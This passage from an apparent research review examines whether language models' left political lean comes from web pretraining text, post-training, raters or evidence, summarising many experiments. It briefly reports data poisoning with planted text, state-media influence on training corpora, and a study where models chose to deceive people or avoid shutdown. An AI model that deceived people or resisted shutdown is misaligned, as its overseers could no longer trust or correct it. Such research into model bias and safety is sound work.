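Experiments that change a model's character or its internal state show that a model can learn a habit from text without showing it by default. *Story Imprinting* trained a model on stories in which helpful characters mentioned one animal and dismissive characters mentioned another. By default, the model mentioned the helpful characters' animal. When an instruction made it dismissive, it switched to the other animal, so it had learned both habits, and its character determined which one appeared.

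Similarly, Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B and used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to identify a pattern in its internal activity that separates Democrats from Republicans. Strengthening or removing that pattern as the model wrote changed the politics of the text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that similar patterns for character traits form early in pretraining and still work after post-training.

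A model's knowledge of political views can still be uneven. A model that learned about conservatism mostly from forums might produce a crude version of it, and a conservative could reasonably complain about that even if the model offered to argue either side.

The three mechanisms also imply different results if a developer adds conservative text to a corpus. If frequency matters most, any large collection of right-leaning documents, including forum posts, should shift the answers to the right. If voice matters most, forum posts should do little, and articles by conservative professors and columnists should do much more. If framing matters most, the added text would have to use different terms and raise different issues, because another thousand articles against "undocumented immigration" would still use the left's term.

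## Does changing the political text change the model?

Ceron and colleagues found correlations, but testing whether the text affects a model's politics requires changing the text and seeing whether the model changes too. Researchers have done this several times since 2023, and the models have generally shifted in the political direction of the text. But the researchers added the text to models that had already been trained. Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which is to pretrain two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in political balance.

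### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of about the same size. Three were news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three were Reddit posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning forums. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, so extreme material is unlikely to explain the results.

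Feng and colleagues then gave the models the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they had it fill in the blank in "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another model classified the response as agreeing or disagreeing.

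The largest shift came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news articles by 0.64. Röttger and colleagues got shifts as large as these on the same test just by rewording the instructions, so some of the smaller ones might not appear with a different prompt.

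Training for longer and on more partisan text didn't push RoBERTa to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suggest that it is hard to change what a model learned in its original pretraining. If so, the balance of the original corpus could matter a good deal, because its effects would be hard to correct with later text.

The models' leanings also seem to reflect what each side was writing at the time. Feng and colleagues split the text at January 20, 2017, when Donald Trump first took office. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the center. But RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than on the earlier ones. The researchers suspect that these forums had become more hostile to the economic establishment.

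### Whose arguments models accept

More people argue with chatbots than give them political quizzes. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) measured how readily four open models from Alibaba and Meta accept a user's arguments. Each model first gave its view on a proposition. A user then defended one side in up to five messages, and the model replied to each.

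Other language models sort the replies into four types. If a user argues for a higher tax on companies, the model could challenge the argument, accept it with a reservation (such as an exemption for small firms), accept it outright, or accept it and add another reason. Only the last two count as "adoption". The language models' labels closely matched human labels for a sample of 100 replies.

The first experiment used 5,376 real debates from Debate.org, a website whose users had answered questions about their politics. By the fifth message, which few debates reached, the models adopted left-wing users' arguments 39 percent of the time and right-wing users' arguments 15.5 percent of the time. Across all the debates, the gap was 7.6 percentage points after adjusting for differences such as how knowledgeable the users seemed.

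The models also favored the left when given both sides of a debate. They favored the left-wing participant in 61 percent of the comparisons that included one, and the right-wing participant in 33 percent of the comparisons that included one. The people who voted on the original debates were much more even-handed.

Debaters choose which side to defend, so left-wing users may have done better because the models already agreed with them. To rule this out, Elbouanani and colleagues had language models play the users and made each political type argue both sides of all 62 Political Compass statements. For example, a left-wing user could oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user could oppose it as state overreach.

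The position a user argued for most affected whether the models adopted the argument. By the last message, the models adopted arguments for progressive positions 68.4 percent of the time and arguments for conservative ones 26.7 percent. But even when the position was the same, they adopted left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than right-wing users'.

The simulated users never stated their politics, so the models were responding to a kind of reasoning rather than a political label. Some of the gap could come from differences in the quality of the arguments, which an OpenAI model wrote. Annotators checked that the quality was comparable, but they could easily have missed slight differences.

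### Training on Wikipedia or Grokipedia

Elbouanani and colleagues then tested whether different training text would change this gap. They found 52,304 political articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, and trained copies of two Alibaba models on either the Wikipedia versions or the Grokipedia versions.

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by a language model from xAI, Elon Musk's company. It launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026). It differs most from Wikipedia on political and controversial subjects. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles on American and British politicians tend to rely more on low-quality sources. They also give more prominence to controversies. The introduction to its article on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman,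 mentions the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state".

Even so, Grokipedia is not strongly right-wing overall. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which both encyclopedias mostly framed issues in left-leaning ways, though Grokipedia was modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model adopted left-wing users' arguments than right-wing users' arguments:

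| Model | Original | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

After training on Grokipedia, neither model had a gap significantly different from zero. The training was light, with a single pass over about 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger one. Meta's training data for Llama 4 was more than 170,000 times as large.

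Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, particularly in the larger model, so part of the change may come from something the two encyclopedias share, such as their style, or from further training itself. The fairest measure of the effect of Grokipedia's content is the difference between the Grokipedia-trained and Wikipedia-trained versions of each model, which was 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger.

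The Wikipedia result also doesn't support the idea that Wikipedia makes models lean left, because training on more of it should then have widened the gap. This is weak evidence, since the original models had almost certainly been trained on Wikipedia already.

A modest difference in slant between two encyclopedias had a surprisingly large effect. Models may be very sensitive to the slant of the last text they are trained on. But the encyclopedias also differ in their sources and in whether people or a machine wrote them, and either difference could affect how a model argues.

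A gap can also close because a model starts accepting nearly all arguments, or hardly any. The larger model's confidence interval after Grokipedia runs from −0.9 to 1.2, about half as wide as after Wikipedia. That would make sense if the model's adoption rate had moved close to 0 or 100 percent. The smaller model's results are harder to explain this way, because before statistical adjustment that model had come to accept arguments from right-wing users more often than from left-wing ones.

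The experiment also shows that a model's default answers don't reliably predict how training on text it writes will affect other models. Grok, xAI's chatbot, leaned left in the Washington Post's test, but training on an encyclopedia written by xAI's model removed a left lean from other models.

### State media

Governments that control the press can change the balance of published text on a scale no American party can. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of Chinese state media from training data to commercial chatbots' answers.

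The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for text that closely matched news articles scripted or promoted by the state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, only 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents but about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, up to 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web.

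Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese. They trained one version on news that the government had scripted, another on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first version's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of text had a similar but weaker effect.

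After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democracy, not an autocracy. The version trained on ordinary web pages still described it as an autocracy.

Each version went through ordinary post-training in English after training on the new text, and the effect survived. However, post-training in English may do little to change a model's answers in Chinese. In Elbouanani and colleagues' experiment, the encyclopedia text came last, so no later training could have weakened its effect.

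Commercial models show the pattern this experiment would predict. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, then had raters compare the answers without knowing which was which. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent.

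A comparison of 37 countries is consistent with the training experiment. Where the press is less free, models tend to describe the government more favorably in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries might write more favorably about their governments for other reasons. But together, the two results are strong evidence that whoever controls the published text can influence models they don't otherwise control.

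The effect of an imbalance in American political text is probably weaker. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be greatest when one institution produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language with little training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which covers 118 million state media articles, found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur. But English is the most common language in most corpora, and no single institution writes its left-leaning text.

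### How different these tests are from the web

In these experiments, the model learned from concentrated political text after its original pretraining. The claim about conservative underrepresentation concerns a mild imbalance, present from the start of training and spread through mostly non-political text. Dolma 3 would be politically balanced if about eight in every 1,000 of its documents leaned right instead of left.

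Text concentrated late in training probably has more effect per document than the same text scattered through pretraining, so a web imbalance may have less effect than these experiments suggest. But an imbalance in a corpus of trillions of tokens involves far more text than any of the experiments added, which could make its effect larger. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

Some evidence comes from models trained from scratch. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that a tiny share of planted text could make small models prefer one company to another. Later fine-tuning weakened the preference, especially in larger models. But all the planted text favored one side of a narrow comparison, while a web corpus contains a lot of text from both sides of politics.

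### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by making three versions of an open corpus such as Dolma 3. The first would keep the present ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, the second would have equal numbers of each, and the third would reverse the ratio. All three would contain the same neutral text. The researchers would pretrain a model on each version, give all the models identical post-training, and measure their political lean before and after post-training.

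If the imbalance causes the lean, the first model should lean left, the second should lean much less, and the third should lean right or at least be the furthest right of the three. If all three lean left by the same amount, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents isn't the cause.

Changing only the politics of the corpus would be difficult. If the added conservative text came from forums and the removed progressive text came from newspapers, the style would change as well. The researchers would need to match documents by topic and type of source, and might have to repeat the scarcer kinds of conservative writing. Errors in the political labels would reduce the political difference between the versions. If framing matters, documents labeled neutral could still expose all three models to one side's terms.

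The closest experiment so far used text about AI instead of politics. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it behave badly. The researchers pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on the same web text except for the material about AI. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in situations where it could, for example, deceive people or avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training. The researchers wrote the added documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

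| Text about AI in pretraining | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra text made up only about 1 percent of the training data, but it was far more focused than political text on the web, with roughly 2,800 documents for each matched question. The second row is more relevant here because the text removed was ordinary web pages that would have been spread throughout pretraining. Removing them, about 9 percent of the documents, lowered the share of bad choices by 14 and 18 points. That makes it more plausible that a feature spread across web text can shape a model's behavior, although removing a subject is different from rebalancing the opinions about it.

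Post-training weakened the effects but didn't erase them. When instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on extra text about good behavior chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unchanged model. But the model trained on extra text about bad behavior also chose it less often than the unchanged model. A political imbalance in pretraining might therefore also shrink, or even reverse, during post-training.

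Tice and colleagues also found that changing only the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit, which supports the suspicion that text seen late in training has more influence. Researchers could run a less expensive version of the political experiment by changing the political balance of only that last tenth, though this would test a late imbalance instead of one present throughout.

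Training many models from scratch on different mixes of data is "prohibitively expensive", according to Waight and colleagues. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours to train on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Training three political versions three times each, to allow for chance differences between runs, would take about 180,000 hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $450,000. A company that trains chatbots could easily afford this, though it is a lot for a university department.

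Other pairs of models exist, but they differ in more than politics. For example, talkie was trained on text from before 1931, and its developers also released a modern model with the same design and amount of computation (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). Comparing the two would show the combined effect of a century of changes in language, knowledge and opinion.

Models with more recent cut-off dates could be more useful. Luo and colleagues mention families of models built for financial research, in which each model was trained only on text from before a particular year between 2000 and 2024. Researchers could give them all the same political test. If models inherit the politics of the people who write, and American graduates have moved left, the later models should lean further left. The hard part would be choosing questions whose political meaning has stayed the same. For example, opposing gay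 marriage was common among Democrats in 2000 but isn't now.

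## Does the lean come from web text or from later training?

If web text makes chatbots lean left, base models should lean left too. In the two best-known early tests, base models came out near the center, and a clear left lean appeared only after post-training. This is the strongest evidence against web text as the cause, but base models are hard to test, and later work has found a mild left lean in some of them.

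### Two tests of base models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer and compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For each question, the match between a model and a group is

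match = 1 − d / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and d is how many steps along the scale the average answer must move to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four options, and the model always picks the first. Half the answers must move one step, so d is 0.5 and the match is 0.83. These are the average matches for seven of the models:

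| Model | Stage | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI) | Base | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| text-ada-001 | After post-training | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | Base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | After post-training | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | Base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-001 | After post-training | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
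| text-davinci-003 | After post-training | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

The base models matched moderates best, and davinci matched conservatives and liberals equally well. Text-davinci-003 matched liberals best. The base models also matched people earning under $30,000 better than people earning over $100,000, while text-davinci-003 matched the higher earners better.

*Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes models trained only on the internet as tending towards less educated, lower-income or conservative views. "Conservative" is too strong a word here, because although three of the four base models scored closer to conservatives than to liberals, the difference was never more than 0.014.

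Post-training also had uneven effects. Text-ada-001 remained closer to conservatives, and AI21's model changed only slightly. The biggest shift, from davinci to text-davinci-003, may not come from post-training alone, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, found a sharper contrast between assistants and base models. He gave 11 political quizzes to 24 assistants, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, the assistants averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions, which is left-libertarian. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the center.

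### Could a central score be noise?

The base models' quiz scores were also almost the same as random answers would produce. Rozado found that 42 percent of their replies were unusable, compared with 11 percent for the assistants. Even the usable replies were doubtful, because the program that assigned replies to quiz options matched Rozado's own reading only 56 percent of the time, versus 93 percent for the assistants. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive for this reason.

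Random answers could also explain why base models matched moderates in the Pew questions. On a question with two options, a model that answers at random splits 50–50. Its match is 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45, but only 0.70 with a group that splits 80–20. Random answers therefore best match the most evenly divided group, which on partisan questions is usually moderates. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with reordered options and different prompts, but a model that answered at random would also give consistent results under those changes.

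Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, measured how consistent such answers are. They took questions from the European Values Study, each with five possible answers, and wrote 5,760 versions of each question. The versions differed only in language, the order of the answers, whether letters or numbers marked them, and whether the prompt ended with a space or a new line. Of more than 30 models, only seven gave their most common answer in over 40 percent of the versions, compared with the 20 percent expected from random choice. All seven had been through post-training. The most consistent, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59 percent. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between languages, but most models' answers to a single version of a question mean little.

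A central score from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no lean, and no evidence that it has a hidden left lean.

### Signs of a lean before post-training

A newer comparison suggests that some base models already lean left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* gave 46 questions from a 2022 survey of American voters to three models, before and after post-training. The study used each model's most common answer over ten runs:

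| Model | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 20% |
| Falcon 3 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 17% |

Random answers would be about half conservative. Qwen's base model was 4 points to the left of that and its assistant was 30, so nearly all of its lean appeared in post-training. Llama's base model was 24 points to the left and its assistant was 33, so most of its lean was present before post-training. Llama is the largest of the three models, and larger models tend to answer more consistently, so its base score is the least likely to be noise. But the comparison was exploratory and covered only three models, and an even split on these questions isn't necessarily the political center.

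Methods that don't use quizzes also find a lean at both stages. In 2025, Rozado compared models' wording with speeches in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, and measured the tone of what they wrote about 290 public figures. All three methods put base models mildly to the left and assistants further left. The comparison with Congress may exaggerate the lean. Even a version of GPT that Rozado had trained on right-wing text used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, perhaps because phrases such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday language than "balanced budget". Base models often write incoherently, though, which could hide part of any lean they have.

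*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results from Potter and colleagues, who found that 18 models favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and more strongly after post-training. In Lerner and Yvon's perplexity tests, the party rankings barely changed with post-training, but perplexity measures how familiar a model is with a party's writing, not how much it agrees with that writing.

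A base model may also have learned its lean from text written by chatbots. Davinci, which was as close to conservatives as to liberals, dates from 2020, before chatbot answers were common online. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, after they had become common. Developers also add model-written text to pretraining data. *Olmo 3* describes a late stage of 100 billion tokens that includes synthetic math problems. Those problems contain little politics, but they show that a recent base model doesn't learn only from what people write online.

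### How raters could create a lean

In preference training, a small majority among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a model's odds of giving a left-leaning answer instead of a right-leaning one start at o, and a share p of raters prefer the left-leaning answer. In the standard theory of preference training, the best a model can do is to change its odds to

new odds = o × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

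where β sets how heavily the training penalizes moving away from the starting model. A common value in direct preference optimization is 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. The table shows the share of left-leaning answers after training:

| Raters who prefer the left-leaning answer | Model starts at 50% | Model starts at 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 12% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 64% |
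| 55% | 88% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | 99% |

The base model's lean stays the same if raters are evenly divided, but even a slight lean among raters outweighs it. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and most rated answers have nothing to do with politics, so the table exaggerates the likely effect. Still, the table is consistent with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer to most questions. Its answers expressed approval of President Biden more than 99 percent of the time, a level of agreement not found in any group of Americans.

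The people who rated answers for OpenAI in 2022 were mostly young and college-educated, many were from Southeast Asia, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's post-trained models matched the opinions of educated, well-off and liberal people best and those of older people poorly. They don't claim that the raters caused this, because OpenAI hasn't published the ratings behind its commercial models.

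### Rules about offense and harm

Developers tell raters and models to avoid demeaning people, and such rules can have unintended political effects. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for an attack on Islam and an attack on Christianity. It refused a blanket attack on Islam and offered to criticize particular laws and movements instead. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, including abuse cover-ups and hostility to science. A developer who wanted to protect religious minorities from abuse could easily produce this difference without aiming to favor the left.

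Results from Labat and colleagues also fit this explanation. The assistant versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B almost never changed sides on whether employers should favor men over women. But Llama's answers on whether work should come before leisure split nearly evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and staying neutral. Preference training may have made answers consistent on questions that touch on discrimination but not on many others. Labat and colleagues suggest studying whether it works this selectively.

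Rules against offense can't directly explain the economic lean. GPT-5.5's answers in the Washington Post's test favored higher taxes on the wealthy, though arguing for lower taxes doesn't insult anyone. The lean could have spread from one subject to another, as in the experiments by Graham and colleagues. If it didn't, the economic lean must have another source, such as the raters' own views or the web text.

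### Answers written by earlier models

Many developers save money by having an existing model write example answers for training a new one. If the existing model leans left, the new one probably will too. Rozado suggested in 2024 that other assistants might have picked up ChatGPT's lean this way, though he thought it would be surprising if every assistant he tested had been trained on its answers.

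Copying could explain why models from rival companies take such similar positions, but not where the lean started. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which already leaned left, two days before ChatGPT.

Copying from OpenAI's models also doesn't explain how those first assistants got their own lean. OLMo 3 would be a good model for measuring the effect of copying, because its fine-tuning data are public and contain several times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents. Researchers could sort the political examples by whether a person or a model wrote the answer, compare the two groups, and then fine-tune the same base model on each group separately.

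A fairly small amount of later training can shift a model's political lean. Rozado moved GPT-3.5 to the right on several political quizzes by fine-tuning it on about 6.8 million tokens of text, including *National Review* articles, book excerpts by writers such as Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 itself had written. Lerner and Yvon cite Weeber and colleagues, who found that post-training in English carried a model's political leaning over to four other languages.

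But a model already has tendencies before post-training begins. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes training models to answer surveys as particular political groups would. Every training method worked less well for centrist and right-leaning groups. The starting model may already have leaned left, or those groups' answers may be harder to predict from a survey.

### Removing the lean with consistency training

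One test of how firmly pretraining fixes the lean is whether a developer can remove it without changing the web text. Phan and colleagues tried to remove a related tendency, which they call covert political bias. A model has this bias if it treats matching requests from the two sides differently, even if it never states an opinion.

They drew up 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model argued for and against each subject, and another model gave it two scores. Sentiment consistency measures whether the tone and framing are equally fair to both sides. Helpfulness consistency measures whether the model gives substantial answers instead of refusing or hedging. The training needs both scores because a model could score well on tone by saying nothing of interest about either side.

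The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, a judge model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest reward to answers midway between the two. It multiplied that reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but empty answer received little or no reward. For the other half, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

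| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model scored higher than every commercial model tested, but it had an advantage because its training covered the same kinds of bias that the test measures. Anthropic's public test of even-handedness is a fairer check because it uses different prompts. The model's score on that test rose from 82 to 98 percent.

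This kind of bias can differ greatly from a model's open lean. Gemini was by far the most balanced model in the Washington Post's test, but here it did only slightly better than GPT-5.5 on tone.

The training had less effect on the positions the model favored. Its choices between US policy proposals became more centrist but stayed within the same range as before. The researchers hadn't trained it to change those choices, so this isn't a failure of the method, but it makes the experiment better evidence about uneven treatment than about the left lean itself.

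Even complete success wouldn't reveal the cause, since a thousand prompts could correct a lean even if it came from trillions of words. The experiment does show that developers don't have to accept the political balance of web text. Simple instructions did less well. Anthropic's instructions for even-handedness raised Claude's score for tone but lowered its score for helpfulness by about as much.

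### What happened with Grok

Elon Musk blamed web text for Grok's left-leaning answers in December 2023, after users shared examples from the new chatbot. He wrote on X that the internet text it was trained on was full of "woke" material and that Grok would improve. In July 2025, xAI told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

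Grok has changed but still leans left. An early version, Grok Beta, was the second least biased of 20 assistants in Rozado's 2025 ranking, though it was moderately left of center. In mid-2026, Grok 4.3 gave more left-only than right-only answers in the Washington Post's test.

Phan and colleagues also found large differences between versions. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best scores of any commercial model they tested, while Grok 4.3 had the worst average and scored only 53 percent on Anthropic's test. These scores don't show which side Grok 4.3 favors. But web text is very unlikely to have changed enough between two versions from the same company to explain the gap, so xAI's training choices are the more likely cause.

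Musk's company, xAI, couldn't get rid of the lean in Grok, but this would show that the lean comes from the web only if xAI had given Grok balanced post-training. The company hasn't published enough about its training to show that it did. It may have changed Grok's answers on a few prominent issues and otherwise used the same methods, and perhaps the same kinds of model-written examples, as its rivals.

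### How the two sources combine

Web text probably gives models a mild push to the left, and post-training usually strengthens it, though the size of each effect varies by model. In the three comparisons of models before and after post-training, the base model already had between about an eighth and three-quarters of the final lean. The three-quarters figure comes from the model with the most trustworthy answers, which is a good reason to think web text matters.

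Post-training affects what users see more than web text does. It can leave a lean in place, amplify it or mask it with answers that give both sides, which is probably why models trained on similar web text differ so much in the Washington Post's test. Raters' views, rules about harm and copied answers are all plausible reasons why post-training so rarely pushes models to the right. If models already leaned slightly left before post-training, that would also help explain it, because training that makes a model more decisive would exaggerate the lean.

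A test that separates the two sources would have to vary both of them. Pretraining models on present and politically balanced versions of a corpus would vary only the first, so researchers would also have to give each model two kinds of post-training. One would be the ordinary kind. The other would use politically balanced examples and equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters. The competing explanations predict different results:

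| Explanation | Present text, ordinary post-training | Present text, balanced post-training | Balanced text, ordinary post-training | Balanced text, balanced post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text alone | Left | Left | Center | Center |
| Post-training alone | Left | Center | Left | Center |
| Each adds a part | Left | Slightly left | Slightly left | Center |
| Post-training amplifies the web's lean | Left | Slightly left | Center | Center |

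The third column of results matters most, because it shows whether ordinary post-training can create a lean in a model that had none. The researchers would also need to measure the result in several ways. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asks a model five direct questions about each politician's post and also has it write a reply and a comment, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a quirk of one format.

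Researchers could run a cheaper version without new pretraining by fine-tuning OLMo 3's base model only on answers about cooking, car repair and other nonpolitical subjects. The model would then be coherent enough to question, but fine-tuning wouldn't have taught it any political answers. If it leaned left, that would be good evidence that the lean came from pretraining. They should repeat the test with answers in several styles, some written by professors and some by mechanics, in case the style itself introduces a lean.

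## Could the lean reflect evidence and not who writes?

If the left's answer to a question is also the better-supported one, an accurate model will look left-leaning no matter who wrote its corpus. For example, most Democrats attribute recent global warming mainly to human activity, and the evidence supports that view. If a model already gives this answer, adding conservative text to its corpus would either leave the answer unchanged or make it less accurate.

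People who argue about this often use "bias" in two senses. As *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* points out, bias in statistics means distance from the truth, but in studies of language models it usually means distance from neutrality. A model could therefore have no bias in the statistical sense and still be far from neutral.

### Facts and values

Accuracy can explain a lean only on questions that evidence can settle. For example, the evidence supports the view, more common on the left, that human activity is warming the climate, and most studies find that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, as critics on the right argue. Evidence can't settle whether a country should accept slower growth in exchange for less inequality, as many on the left would, or whether the right to own a gun is worth some loss of public safety, as many on the right believe.

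Many political questions combine fact and value. How many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate is a question of fact. Two people who agree on the number can still vote differently if they disagree about how many lost jobs higher pay would justify, which is a question of value.

*Left Leaning Models* (2025) gives an example of models leaning left on values. The study varied several features of an economy at once to see which ones drove models' choices between policies. Low unemployment, low inequality, financial stability and environmental protection strongly affected the choices, while growth, government debt and inflation generally mattered less. No finding in economics shows how much growth a reduction in inequality is worth, so accuracy can't explain the models' priorities.

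*NewsBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems report news, requires a model to correct a false premise in a loaded question but to give a balanced answer to a question about what ought to happen. By those standards, a model would do badly if it treated vaccines causing autism as an open question or presented only one side on abortion.

The mix of questions in a test limits how far accuracy could make a model lean. Suppose a test has 10 factual questions and 20 about values, and the evidence favors the left on seven of the factual questions and the right on three. A model that is accurate on facts and neutral on values would give seven left-leaning answers, three right-leaning ones and 20 balanced ones. GPT-5.5's answers in the Washington Post's test were far more one-sided than that, so accuracy alone can't explain them.

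*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) gives modest support to the accuracy explanation on factual questions. In its two studies, participants checked headlines with a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot, and the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate in both. But the chatbots' accuracy depended partly on which websites the researchers let each one use.

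### Reward models trained on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues describe the best-known experiment on truth and political lean in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The examples in MIT News' *Study* include a call for heavy government subsidies for health care and a claim that private markets are the best way to keep it affordable.

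Fulay and colleagues first scored the statements with three public reward models trained on human preferences. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was wider in the larger models. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not explain the wider gap.

Human preferences include opinions, so the researchers next trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They trained three Pythia base models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, separately on each of four datasets: science questions, statements drawn from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts written by language models. One true statement was that the British Museum is in London, and one false statement was that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

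The researchers removed political content, which appeared in about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. The reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

Fulay and colleagues also checked whether style could explain the result. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model could learn to score statements containing it lower. They trained a simple model that looks only at runs of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the facts written by language models, so style may explain that part of the result. On the other three sets, its scores had no clear relationship to those of the larger models.

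The lean varied a lot by topic. Each number in the table is the study's overall effect plus its adjustment for that topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
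| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Health care | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

If the lean came from evidence, it should be strongest where the evidence is clearest. In the models trained on facts, the lean was weaker on climate change than on labor unions, LGBTQ rights and immigration, where much of the disagreement is about values. The models trained on human preferences leaned furthest left on climate change, but almost as far left on animal rights.

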